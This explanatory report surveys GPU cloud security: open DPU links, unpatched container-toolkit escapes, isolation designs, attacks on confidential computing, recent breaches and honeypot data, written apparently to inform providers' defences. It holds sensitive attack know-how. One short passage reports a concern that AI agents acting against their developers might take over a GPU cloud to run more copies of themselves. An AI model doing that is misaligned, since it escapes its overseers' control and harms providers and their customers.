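Many GPU servers have a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. NVIDIA sells DPUs under the name BlueField and includes them in the server design it recommends. Cloud providers use them to run firewalls and keep tenants' traffic apart, which frees the server's main processor for other work. Running these controls on the DPU should also prevent a tenant with root on the server from changing the rules, but only if the tenant can't get into the card.

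By default, a server's administrator can install software on the processor of its NVIDIA card through an internal link called RShim. This makes sense for a company whose own employees administer its servers. But GPU clouds often rent out whole servers with root access, which makes the customer the administrator, and the card is supposed to control the customer's traffic. NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode that closes the link and stops the server from installing firmware on the card, but the provider has to turn it on.

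The testers looked for the link at a handful of providers and found it open on at least one server. A tenant on such a server could try to change the rules that separate her from other tenants, or attack flaws in the card's software.

The damage could outlast the rental. Before giving a server to the next customer, a careful provider reinstalls its operating system, which overwrites the server's disk. The DPU's operating system and firmware are stored on the card, so reinstalling the server doesn't change them. Altered software on the card would keep running, and the next customer's network traffic would pass through it. That customer couldn't remove it even by erasing and reinstalling everything on the server.

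Nanos and colleagues base this claim on the card's design and on NVIDIA's documentation, which allows a server to install a complete new system on its card. They don't describe testing it by altering a DPU and checking whether the change survived a reinstallation. Their reasoning is sound, but it is less certain how easily an attacker could use this method to do damage. A provider can prevent such an attack by using the zero-trust mode and rewriting the card's software and firmware between customers.

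Servers usually contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets staff restart or reinstall the server remotely. Some providers had left the network for these controllers open to tenants, and the testers could use it to learn about other customers.

### A year-old flaw and a second barrier

NVIDIA fixed NVIDIAScape, the flaw in one of its toolkit's hooks, in July 2025. Nine months to a year later, the testers still found toolkits without the fix. At several providers, they used a specially built image to escape from a container and gain root on the machine beneath it.

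That machine was a virtual one, still separated from the physical server, and they didn't try to break out of it. Nanos and colleagues conclude that platforms which put every container inside a virtual machine are much safer than those that rely on containers alone. The test supports this, but it doesn't show how strong the virtual machine barrier was. The article also reports escapes from virtual machines on shared servers, so that barrier evidently failed in some cases.

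Well-regarded providers had old software too. Microsoft's Azure, which held a Gold rating at the time, had recent enough versions of the container toolkit and runc in its Kubernetes environment, but its NVIDIA driver was older than the minimum SemiAnalysis recommends. An unnamed provider with a Bronze rating failed all four checks, which covered CUDA, runc, Docker and network card firmware. An old version number is weaker evidence of a vulnerability than a working escape, because some suppliers add security fixes to old versions.

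Only a few of the providers had an automated system for following security bulletins. The others mostly installed updates on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. A provider that updates once a month could have run a vulnerable toolkit for weeks after Wiz published its working example of NVIDIAScape. SemiAnalysis recommends that providers join an NVIDIA programme that gives them advance notice of flaws, so they can prepare updates before the details become public.

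### When a tenant sells access to a model

One tenant on the shared Kubernetes cluster sold access to open models, both directly and through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services. Its users may never have heard of the GPU cloud it ran on. An attacker who got into the tenant's containers could read users' prompts, and Nanos and colleagues warn that the attacker might also be able to change the replies.

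A false reply can mislead someone in an ordinary chat, but it can do far more harm to someone using an agent, a program that acts on a model's output. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent sends her request to the model, receives a list of commands and file changes, and carries them out on her computer. If an attacker adds a command that downloads a malicious program, the agent may run that too, with access to her files and passwords. Many agents require permission before running a command, but some developers turn this off to save time.

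An encrypted connection wouldn't reveal the change. Encryption protects the reply on its way to the user, and the attacker would alter it before it left the company's server.

The testers showed that one tenant could run code as another. This would put an attacker in a good position to try altering replies, though the testers didn't demonstrate an altered reply. Users can reduce the risk by running agents in a sandbox that contains no valuable credentials and by reviewing commands before they run.

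In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks, a company that sells access to models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a first breach that exposed customers' secrets and billing information. In a second, the intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an unnamed cloud provider that hosted them. They also took unfinished model weights and parts of some customers' datasets, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, but Fireworks found no evidence that prompts, replies or live traffic had leaked.

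Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, nevertheless had to tell customers that the intruders had seen chat transcripts. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the transcripts came from fewer than 1% of customers' workspaces. Both accounts may be right, because Notion had also used Fireworks to classify how its customers used AI, and that work may have left stored copies of conversations there.

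The attack on Cursor, which makes a popular coding program, ended much as SemiAnalysis had feared, with malicious software offered to developers. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to a key that Cursor had given Fireworks for sharing data. The attacker used the key to copy old records of coding-agent sessions, found credentials in a few of them, and used these to enter some of Cursor's internal tools. The attacker used another stolen credential to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension where Cursor's users download add-ons. It stayed there for about eleven hours, and up to 5,000 people may have received it. Cursor says its live requests to models were not exposed, so the attacker reached these developers without altering the models' replies.

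Customers can't easily check what data a seller of model access keeps, and stored prompts give an intruder more to steal. Nanos and colleagues reported in *Cybersecurity Monday* that several sellers had broken a promise not to store data, and that OpenRouter had removed 125 services advertised with that promise.

### Providers' replies and outside evidence

Few GPU clouds encourage outsiders to look for flaws. SemiAnalysis knows of only one, Together, that pays people who report them. The others offer at most a contact address.

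vCluster provides the best outside support for the audit's findings on the shared Kubernetes cluster. The company says SemiAnalysis contacted it before publication and that it helped the provider move to a safer design. vCluster has an interest in blaming the provider's choices rather than its own software, and it sells the kind of system it recommends. But its account confirms that the provider put outside customers on shared nodes, which was the root of the problem.

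Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, reached a similar view of the industry while looking for a provider. Prior (2026), in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*, reports that he found only one provider, apparently Nebius, whose safeguards he would trust with customers' work. Wendell said that some leading GPU clouds "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms or physical datacenter security practices". This is an experienced buyer's opinion, but he published no test results, and Databricks is a Nebius customer.

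In response to the audit, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever urged GPU clouds to strengthen their security and asked companies with capable AI models to help them. Nanos and colleagues report that he worried AI agents acting against their developers' wishes might take over a GPU cloud to run more copies of themselves.

Nobody appears to have repeated SemiAnalysis's tests independently. To repeat most of them, outsiders would need to know which providers were involved, and those providers had changed the systems, or said they had, by the time the article appeared.

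## Which forms of isolation stop which attacks

In SemiAnalysis's audit, the testers who escaped from containers were still inside virtual machines. If the providers had run those containers directly on a physical server, the same image would have given the testers root over every tenant on that server. The table compares five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
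|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | Ordinary programs reading each other's files | Flaws in the kernel, toolkit and driver; leaks through a shared GPU | None extra |
| Container with gVisor | Most kernel flaws and some driver flaws | Toolkit flaws; flaws in the driver commands that models need | Slower memory copying; fewer supported drivers |
| Small virtual machine with its own GPU | Kernel, toolkit and driver flaws, which reach only the tenant's own machine | Flaws in the hypervisor and GPU firmware; timing leaks through the host | A whole GPU per tenant |
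| Full virtual machine with its own GPU | The same | The same, with more simulated hardware to attack | A whole GPU per tenant |
| Dedicated physical server | Attacks by neighbours on the same machine | Shared networks and management systems; whatever the last tenant left behind | Every GPU in the server |

An attacker with a valid credential can get past any of these barriers. The barriers also do little to protect a tenant whose own inference server has a flaw, because an attacker who exploits that flaw is already on the tenant's side of the barrier.

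### Containers and gVisor

gVisor handles most of a container's requests itself, but it can't do this for GPU requests, because only NVIDIA's driver can operate the chip. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a compromise. The developers ran many GPU programs, noted which driver commands they used, and made a list. gVisor passes the listed commands to the real driver on the host and blocks the rest.

gVisor protects the host from most flaws in the Linux kernel and from driver flaws in commands that aren't on its list. A flaw in a listed command is as dangerous as it would be in a plain container. The list has to include at least some memory-management commands, because models can't run without them, and Quarkslab found its two driver flaws in that group. gVisor adds no separation inside the GPU, so Rowhammer and the side channels still work. It doesn't stop flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit either, because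 the toolkit prepares the container from outside gVisor.

gVisor can also delay a driver update. NVIDIA sometimes changes the format of its commands between versions, so each release of gVisor supports only certain drivers. An operator who needs an urgent fix may have to wait for gVisor to support it, although gVisor's own developers tell users to install driver updates promptly. gVisor also doesn't support the device files that MIG mainly relies on, which makes it hard to combine the two.

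gVisor's developers call the slowdown for GPU work negligible but give no measurements. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about the competing product Edera, measured a start-up time of 0.68 seconds for gVisor and 0.57 for Docker. It also found that gVisor copied data in memory noticeably more slowly.

gVisor handles containers' file requests but doesn't necessarily give each container a private copy of a file, so containers may still share files on the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) studies leaks through the page cache, where the host keeps file data that programs have recently read. Reading from this cache is much faster than reading from disk, so a tenant can time reads of a shared file to tell whether someone else has just used it.

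### Virtual machines with their own GPU

Kata Containers starts each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine. Firecracker, which AWS developed, creates virtual machines with very little simulated hardware, so there is less to attack. In either case, tenants get their own kernel.

If the provider also gives the virtual machine a whole GPU, the driver and toolkit run inside it. An attacker who exploits them gains root inside her own virtual machine. This arrangement also weakens the Rowhammer attacks, because the GPU's memory contains no other tenant's data. GPUBreach took over the host by sending false messages to the host's driver, but here the messages would go to the driver in the attacker's virtual machine. The IOMMU has to block the GPU from accessing host memory outside that virtual machine. In Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough*, the plug-in that assigns GPUs this way won't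 start if the IOMMU is off.

Support for GPUs in small virtual machines is patchy. Depot's *The differences between QEMU microvm and Cloud Hypervisor* reports that Cloud Hypervisor can pass a GPU to a virtual machine, while QEMU's small "microvm" needs extra configuration to do so. A proposal to add GPU passthrough to Firecracker rules out snapshots, which are saved copies of a running machine that providers use to start new ones quickly. The Kubernetes feature is at an early "alpha" stage and off by default.

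Virtual machines are only slightly slower than bare servers. *Goldilocks Isolation* measured start-up times of 1.9 seconds for Kata and 2.4 seconds for Firecracker, which hardly matters when a server then spends much longer loading a model. OpenNebula found that an NVIDIA GB200 GPU was only 0.21% slower at matrix arithmetic in a virtual machine than on the bare server, but that test mostly measures the chip, which works the same way in both cases. VMware ran a broader set of AI tests on H100s and reached 95% to 100% of the bare server's speed. Both companies sell virtualization software, but their results agree.

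A tenant with a whole GPU can still leak information to neighbours. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, put an attacker and a victim on separate GPUs in one server. Both GPUs used the host's memory, so the attacker's reads slowed down when the victim's GPU wrote to many different parts of it. The attacker could time these reads to tell how long the victim's model spent on each answer.

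From those times, the researchers could rank the model's answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). For some models, they could also tell with up to 95.5% accuracy whether the model had refused a request, because its refusals were shorter than its answers. The attack works only on models that constantly move data to the host's memory, and it failed on about a third of the victim programs they tried. A standard vLLM set-up with LMCache moved data in bursts and didn't leak measurably.

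The leak disappeared when Song and colleagues switched off the IOMMU, which looks up addresses in tables stored in the host's memory. These lookups cause much of the delay that the attacker measures. Providers that pass GPUs to virtual machines need the IOMMU, so turning it off isn't practical for them. They can instead place tenants on GPUs served by different memory controllers, which reduced the slowdown from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one. The researchers showed the leak between containers and between user accounts but did not report it between virtual machines. It seems likely there too, because two virtual machines can share a memory controller.

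### Dedicated servers

A tenant who rents a whole server doesn't share it with other tenants, so an attacker who rents one can use Rowhammer, side channels and container escapes to reach only her own work. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI developers rent bare-metal servers from GPU clouds for this reason, and generally give the provider's staff only read access to their systems.

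A tenant on a dedicated server still shares networks and management systems with other customers, and the audit found serious mistakes in both. Tenants also usually have root on the physical machine, which makes it easier for them to alter the firmware or the computer inside the network card, and a previous tenant may have changed them already. A hypervisor can block a virtual machine's access to much of this hardware, so a provider can make a dedicated server safer by running the tenant's software in a virtual machine.

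### When two barriers fail together

Engineers often put one barrier inside another, such as a container inside a virtual machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a probability of 0.1 of getting through the container and 0.02 of getting through the virtual machine. If the two failures are independent, the probability of both is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or one in 500.

Now suppose there is also a probability of 0.01 that she finds something that defeats both barriers at once, such as an administrator's password. The overall probabilities stay at 0.1 and 0.02. For that to be true, the barriers must fail with probabilities of about 0.0909 and 0.0101 when she doesn't find the password. The probability that both fail is then:

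0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0909 × 0.0101) ≈ 0.0109

That is about one in 92, more than five times the earlier figure, even though each barrier is as strong as before. More than 90% of the risk comes from the shared weakness, so strengthening the container would make little difference.

A GPU driver can be a weakness shared by different forms of isolation. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Markettos, Napierała and colleagues, 2025) describes the kernel part of GPU drivers as prone to flaws because it is large and complex. If a provider runs some containers directly on a host whose kernel is also the hypervisor, one driver flaw can expose both the containers and the virtual machines. With virtual GPUs, NVIDIA supplies both the driver inside the virtual machine and the manager outside it, and both process the same commands, so they could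 contain the same mistake.

An attacker with a stolen credential may not need to break either barrier, which is one possible explanation of the NHN Cloud breach. Patching habits can also leave both barriers weak at once, because a provider that updates everything once a month will have an old toolkit and an old hypervisor in the same weeks.

Two barriers still help, because the probability that both fail is never higher than the probability that the stronger one fails, which is 0.02 here. But a provider shouldn't multiply the probabilities until it has looked for single failures that would break both barriers. Nanos and colleagues apply much the same test when they call a design bad if one mistake can expose another tenant's data.

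### The price of an unshared GPU

Strong isolation is expensive mainly because it leaves capacity unused. OpenStack's *Attaching physical PCI devices to guests* explains that a device passed to one virtual machine can't be shared with another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a GPU costs $2 an hour and four customers each need a fifth of one. Each pays 50 cents an hour if they share a GPU, or $2 if each has their own. A 5% slowdown from virtualization would add only about 10 cents to the $2.

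gVisor's developers argue that their design allows more customers per machine. According to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, it takes and releases the host's memory as an ordinary container does, so less of it sits idle than with virtual machines. That saves money on ordinary servers. On an AI server, the GPU is usually the scarcer resource, and containers that share one under gVisor have no more protection from each other inside the chip than plain containers do.

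Customers with large models avoid this trade-off, because a model that fills eight GPUs leaves no room for anyone else. The choice is harder for those who run small models or use GPUs only occasionally. MIG is the obvious compromise for them, if they can accept the timing leaks that researchers have found between partitions. There is also some reason to doubt providers' claims that they can't afford to leave GPUs idle, because monitoring records exposed by one provider showed SemiAnalysis's testers that many tenants' GPUs were idle.

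### How GPU confidential computing works

All of these arrangements require the tenant to trust the provider's hypervisor or staff. Confidential computing is meant to remove that requirement. NVIDIA introduced it for GPUs with the Hopper generation. It works with a protected virtual machine on the main processor, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Gu and colleagues, in their study of the H100, pieced together how it starts up:

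1. The customer starts the protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. Each piece of its firmware needs a valid NVIDIA signature before it can run. A firewall then blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and nearly all of its control settings.
3. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret, and use it to make separate keys for each channel between them.
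4. The GPU provides attestation, which is proof of what is running. It signs a report on its firmware and settings, using a key derived from a secret in the chip. The virtual machine checks that the signature traces back to NVIDIA and that the contents match values NVIDIA has published. The main processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine.
5. The model's owner checks both reports. Only then does she send the key that decrypts the model, and the GPU can start work.
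6. The virtual machine encrypts the data and leaves it in an ordinary memory buffer. The GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it inside its protected memory. Results return the same way.

An intruder who installs malware on the hypervisor, as happened at NHN Cloud, could read the memory of every virtual machine on it unless the machines use confidential computing, in which case she should see only encrypted data.

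#### What it doesn't protect

Confidential computing protects a virtual machine only from attacks that come from outside it. If a malicious model file runs code inside the virtual machine, or a request exploits a flaw in vLLM, the attacker can read everything the compromised program can read and misuse any credentials stored inside. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine fully controls the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who takes over the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

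The provider can also still switch the machine off. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, explains that the hypervisor controls when a virtual machine runs and may stop it at any time.

Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the model's weights as encrypted everywhere, including in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, states that the GPU controls access to its memory but stores the weights there unencrypted. Gu and colleagues also say that code and data have to be unencrypted in GPU memory while the GPU uses them. *CloakLM*'s account is more convincing because it also explains why the memory is left unencrypted, which is that encryption would slow down every access. To exploit the unencrypted memory physically,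 an attacker would have to open the chip's package and probe the memory inside, with a high risk of destroying it.

#### The analysis of NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues also examined six routes for data between the virtual machine and the H100. On most of them, the contents were encrypted but some of the surrounding information wasn't. When the driver sent commands to the GPU, for example, the host could see when each command started and finished. The host could also make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing unencrypted counters.

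On another route, the time a transfer took could reveal its size. On a third route, the signal that the GPU had finished erasing old data was unprotected, so a hostile host could tamper with it. The firewall also left 1,042 of about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control area readable, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what they contain.

The researchers found weaknesses but didn't recover a prompt or any model weights. They couldn't assess the route that carries most of a model's data, because that part of NVIDIA's software is closed-source. They also tested only one GPU at a time. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed information and making the timing more uniform.

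### Attacks on confidential computing

Most successful attacks have targeted the main processor, which matters for GPUs because the protected virtual machine runs on that processor. Some of these attacks need physical access, including TEE.fail, which The Hacker News (2025) described in October. It came weeks after two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, and worked on servers with DDR5 memory rather than the older DDR4 that those two targeted.

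Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that the processors' memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. They placed a device between a memory module and the server, recorded the encrypted traffic, and matched repeated patterns to work out one of the keys that Intel's system uses for attestation. With that key, they could sign false reports for any machine. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but this team built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts.

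The team also passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into a GPU. They used a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and ran the AI workload with no protection. The report proved that a protected GPU existed, but not that it was running the customer's model.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a $159 device that makes some writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads old data and cannot tell that it is out of date. On Intel's system, the team used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory. They could also make a virtual machine with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. An attacker can install the device in minutes and do the rest through software. The team doesn't report a test with a GPU, but by Gu and colleagues' reasoning, control of the virtual machine would be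 enough.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is designed to stop. Intel (2025) took the same position. This is reasonable for customers who fear hackers or other tenants, but less helpful for those who want protection from the provider, whose technicians can open the server. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers check that the processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific processors they already know about. Both methods require some of the trust in the provider that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

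Other attacks need only software, so a remote intruder who controls the hypervisor might use them. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that redirects some of the processor's internal traffic while the processor sets up its protections. The set-up appears to succeed, but important parts never take effect. The hypervisor can then read and change the virtual machine's memory, or forge its attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan processors, the first with SEV-SNP. A machine with old, vulnerable firmware could then pass as an updated one.

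Researchers have also attacked the connection between the customer and the machine. In a diversion attack, the customer checks a genuine protected machine but ends up sending her data to a different one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the proof that a machine is genuine to the connection, and that none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI.

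Even so, confidential computing makes theft much harder for an intruder on the hypervisor, who could otherwise just read the memory. Customers should treat it as an extra barrier, and a passed attestation check as good evidence rather than proof.

### What confidential computing costs

*Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and Zhou, 2024) measured a slowdown below 5% for most typical requests to language models. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns of 1% to 3% for well-configured servers and 30% to 40% for inference servers with standard settings.

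Most of the difference came from how the server sends work to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it reaches the GPU over an encrypted channel. In one test, producing a token took 181 commands, and confidential mode raised the time from about 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the researchers recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower because the GPUs constantly exchange data that they have to encrypt.

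Zhu and colleagues work at Phala, which makes software that TEE.fail broke, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. Both teams have an interest in reporting low figures, though Asad and Grunseid published the high ones. Neither team's figures include the GPU capacity a provider loses by giving each tenant a whole chip.

Giving each pod its own protected virtual machine also takes more memory, which adds up for customers who run many small pods. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) measured about 2 GB of extra memory per pod for Confidential Containers, which works this way. The paper's own design needs only 2 MB because it doesn't give each pod a virtual machine, but this also makes the barrier between pods weaker. Some of the software is still immature. According to *qemu-kvm rpm*, an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, passing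 a GPU to a Kata container on SEV-SNP depended on temporary patches.

### Measures that work with any barrier

A provider can considerably reduce its risk without changing its hardware. The evidence for the measures below comes from breaches and audits where they were missing, not from controlled comparisons.

Nanos and colleagues argue that a monthly patching schedule is now too slow, because attackers can use AI models to turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack. They recommend joining NVIDIA's programme for advance notice. They also quote Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development and considers private lists a waste of time for flaws found with AI, since other people will find them with their own models. He may be right about secrecy, but a few days' warning still helps GPU clouds plan driver updates, which interrupt customers' jobs. Official deadlines can be very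 short for flaws that attackers are already using, such as the three days CISA allowed for the Ray flaw.

**Admission rules** can block privileged pods. Hugging Face had no such rule, and the intruding agents used a privileged pod to become root on a node. Some system software needs these pods, so administrators have to make exceptions, and each exception should cover only the program that needs it.

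Networks should deny connections by default, so that tenants' machines can't connect to each other or to management systems unless someone has permitted it. The provider has to test the rules from a tenant's machine, because the worst failure in the audit involved rules that existed but didn't work.

Short-lived credentials help only if they expire before the attacker has finished. At Hugging Face, the storage driver's tokens were still valid when the agents became administrators of two clusters. Limiting what each credential can do would have helped more.

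Before giving a server to a new customer, the provider should **cleanly reprovision** it by erasing its disks, reinstalling its software, and rewriting the firmware and the system on its network card. The provider can't rent out the server during this work, so a provider with a waiting list will be tempted to skip it. Customers usually can't tell whether the provider has done it.

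## How often these paths are used, and what harm follows

Researchers have published many ways to attack the AI compute layer, but criminals are publicly known to have used only a few of them. Whether the layer is a new and high-impact way into AI systems therefore depends on whether published research counts as evidence or only known criminal use does.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it can show | What it leaves open |
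|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed breach | ShadowRay, NHN Cloud, Hugging Face | Attackers got in, and roughly what they reached | How common such breaches are, and sometimes which flaw the attackers used |
| Attack on an exposed server | Honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do | What attackers try, and how soon | Whether it works on a well-defended system |
| Demonstration at a real provider | The escapes at Replicate and DigitalOcean, SemiAnalysis's audit | A service with paying customers was open to attack | Whether anyone else had found the same way in |
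| Laboratory result | GPUThor, most of the leaks between MIG partitions | The attack is possible on that hardware | Whether a busy cloud meets its conditions |

Researchers have demonstrated container escapes on real providers' systems. There is stronger evidence that attackers have used driver flaws, because NHN Cloud blames them for its breach. Rowhammer and the MIG leaks have no known victims, but this is only weak evidence that nobody uses them. An attacker who times memory reads leaves no suspicious login, and a provider that noticed the attack would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

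### What attackers go after

The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that it has evidence attackers are using. It added a flaw in Ray in August 2026, but LiteLLM had the most trouble of any AI product that year. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards an organisation's requests to models from many companies and holds the keys for them. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) describes a May entry for a flaw that gave attackers access to the gateway's database. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported another, which let any logged-in user run commands on the host.

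A third LiteLLM flaw followed on September 2, when CISA added seven flaws at once. Forkast counted three of the seven as AI infrastructure and called it the first batch in which AI made up nearly half. That count is generous, because the seven flaws listed in eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) include one in Kestra, which runs workflows of many kinds, and one in Starlette, a general framework for web services that vLLM uses. The LiteLLM entries are few compared with the 215 exploited flaws that Recorded Future (2026) counted across all kinds of software in the first half of 2026, up from 161 a year earlier.

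CISA's catalogue lists only flaws with CVE numbers, so it can't include stolen passwords. It also can't include the driver flaw at NHN Cloud until somebody identifies it.

#### Honeypot figures

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on decoys of the model server Ollama between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 80,469 (88%) came from two internet addresses over eleven days. These sessions sent harmless prompts, most often "hi", to see which models would answer. Both addresses had previously been used to exploit other flaws, so GreyNoise thinks a professional attacker was looking for badly configured servers that would give free access to commercial models. GreyNoise also recorded a separate campaign that tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers, which it says was probably the work of security researchers.

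The large number therefore comes mostly from one operator searching for open model servers. It shows that someone thought a list of these servers was worth building, but it is very weak evidence of how many attackers there are.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* gives no totals, but it describes what attackers did after they got in. Several installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and one hid it in a folder named to look like part of an AI coding tool. Attackers took LiteLLM's master key from the memory of the running program because it wasn't in a file. That required knowing the software well, so at least some attackers had prepared for AI systems in particular.

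Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on another set of decoys. Zenity Labs spread the decoys across several cloud providers and regions, which helps distinguish targeted attacks from internet-wide scans.

All these decoys imitate internet-facing services, so they record only the start of an attack path. A fake chat server can't record an escape from a container on a shared GPU node, because it isn't connected to one. Honeypots will therefore make gateways look like the main target whether or not they are.

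#### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

Attackers exploited the LiteLLM database flaw within days of its publication, and Zenity's decoys recorded attacks on a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days. Attackers are no slower to exploit flaws in ordinary cloud software. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes criminals installing mining software about 48 hours after the disclosure of a flaw in React, a popular web framework. According to Wiz, attackers who target open-source AI software often start even earlier, when the fix appears in the public code and before the flaw has a CVE number.

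None of these honeypot studies or known breaches involves NVIDIAScape, the 2025 toolkit flaw, although Wiz's working exploit has been public since July of that year. Perhaps few criminals have an account on a platform where the exploit would work, or perhaps nobody is monitoring the machines on those platforms.

The flaw's public record, published by MITRE (2025) and last updated in February 2026, still lists "Exploitation: none". CISA made that assessment the day after the example appeared, so it doesn't rule out later exploitation.

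#### Counting exposed servers

Internet scans count the machines that respond, which can differ greatly from the number of victims, as Oligo's figure for open Ray servers showed. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) is more informative because it also reports whether exposed servers returned data. Wiz found servers that connect AI agents to outside tools and data open without a login in hundreds of cloud environments, and over a third of these servers returned real data to an anonymous caller. One revealed the balance of a named person's retirement account.

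### Whether flaws are becoming more common

In August 2026, Nanos and colleagues checked whether the number of known software flaws had jumped now that AI models find them quickly, and they mostly found no jump. New CVE entries per quarter showed no clear change for the NVIDIA driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, the core software in their tests of GPU clouds. The Linux kernel was on track for its highest monthly count in August, but June had been about average, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

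They did find a clear rise in the AI software of NVIDIA and AMD. There are at least three explanations:

- Researchers may be using AI models to find flaws that were always there. AI developers took up these tools early, so their own software is a natural place to see the effect.
- The software may have changed faster and gained more users. Nanos and colleagues think this the simplest explanation.
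- Developers may be using AI to write code that contains new mistakes.

Knowing the age of each flaw would help decide between these explanations. Flaws newly found in old code would suggest better searching, while flaws in recent code would suggest the other two explanations. Nanos and colleagues mention a flaw in Google's Chrome browser that went unnoticed for 13 years, which shows that old mistakes remain to be found, but one browser flaw is weak evidence about GPU software.

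The flat counts are also ambiguous because reviewers may have a backlog of reports, and some researchers may see no point in registering a flaw that others with the same AI model will have already found. Nanos and colleagues checked whether engineers were skipping disclosure and just adding fixes to the code, but this didn't seem to be happening.

The paper also found a statistically significant rise among members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that uses AI to find flaws in widely used software, compared with organisations outside it. However, members have an incentive to advertise many repairs. The paper also reports many other tests that found no significant effect, and at the usual 5% threshold, twenty tests of effects that don't exist will produce one "significant" result on average.

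The flat line for the driver may already be out of date, because NVIDIA disclosed 98 display-driver flaws on a single day a month after the article appeared. None of these counts measures attacks. A provider that learns of 98 flaws has more work to do, but it may well be safer than when only an attacker knew about them.

### The 37% estimate

SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that Wiz analysed more than 100,000 public cloud environments and predicted that about 37% "could be vulnerable" to NVIDIAScape. The most widely repeated figure about the flaw comes from this estimate but is stated less cautiously. The Hacker News, for example, wrote that it "affects 37% of cloud environments".

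If an environment means all of one organisation's cloud accounts, as it usually does in such studies, one forgotten test machine is enough to put a large company in the 37%. Wiz also noted in 2024 that the toolkit comes pre-installed on many AI platforms and virtual machine images, so a machine can have the vulnerable version without anyone choosing to install it, and never run a stranger's container.

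Wiz's figure for the toolkit's 2024 flaw was similar, at "over 35%" (Trend Micro reported it as 33%), though the two flaws had different causes and affected different versions. The percentages are probably similar because almost nobody has installed an update on the day a flaw becomes public, so both mostly measure how common the toolkit is. If so, the 37% may be too high, because toolkits older than version 1.17.5 were vulnerable to NVIDIAScape only in one configuration.

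The estimate is still useful for showing how much software depends on one component. The share of environments where an attacker could reach another customer must be much smaller, because most companies run their own images on their own rented machines. For providers that run strangers' images, SemiAnalysis's audit is better evidence, because its testers exploited the flaw at several of them.

### What a score of 9.0 leaves out

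The record for NVIDIAScape includes the answers from which NVIDIA calculated its severity score. The attacker needs to be on a neighbouring network and have a basic account. The attack is easy, nobody else has to do anything, and the damage spreads beyond the toolkit to secrecy, integrity and availability alike. The CVSS formula turns these answers into an impact of 6.05 and an exploitability of 2.27, and for a flaw whose damage spreads in this way it calculates:

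1.08 × (6.05 + 2.27) ≈ 8.98, rounded up to 9.0

With the other answers unchanged, if the attacker could come from any network, exploitability would be 3.11 and the score 9.9. If she had to start on the machine itself, exploitability would be 2.01 and the score 8.8, which is no longer "critical". Customers upload images to a GPU cloud over the internet, so 9.9 would be defensible there.

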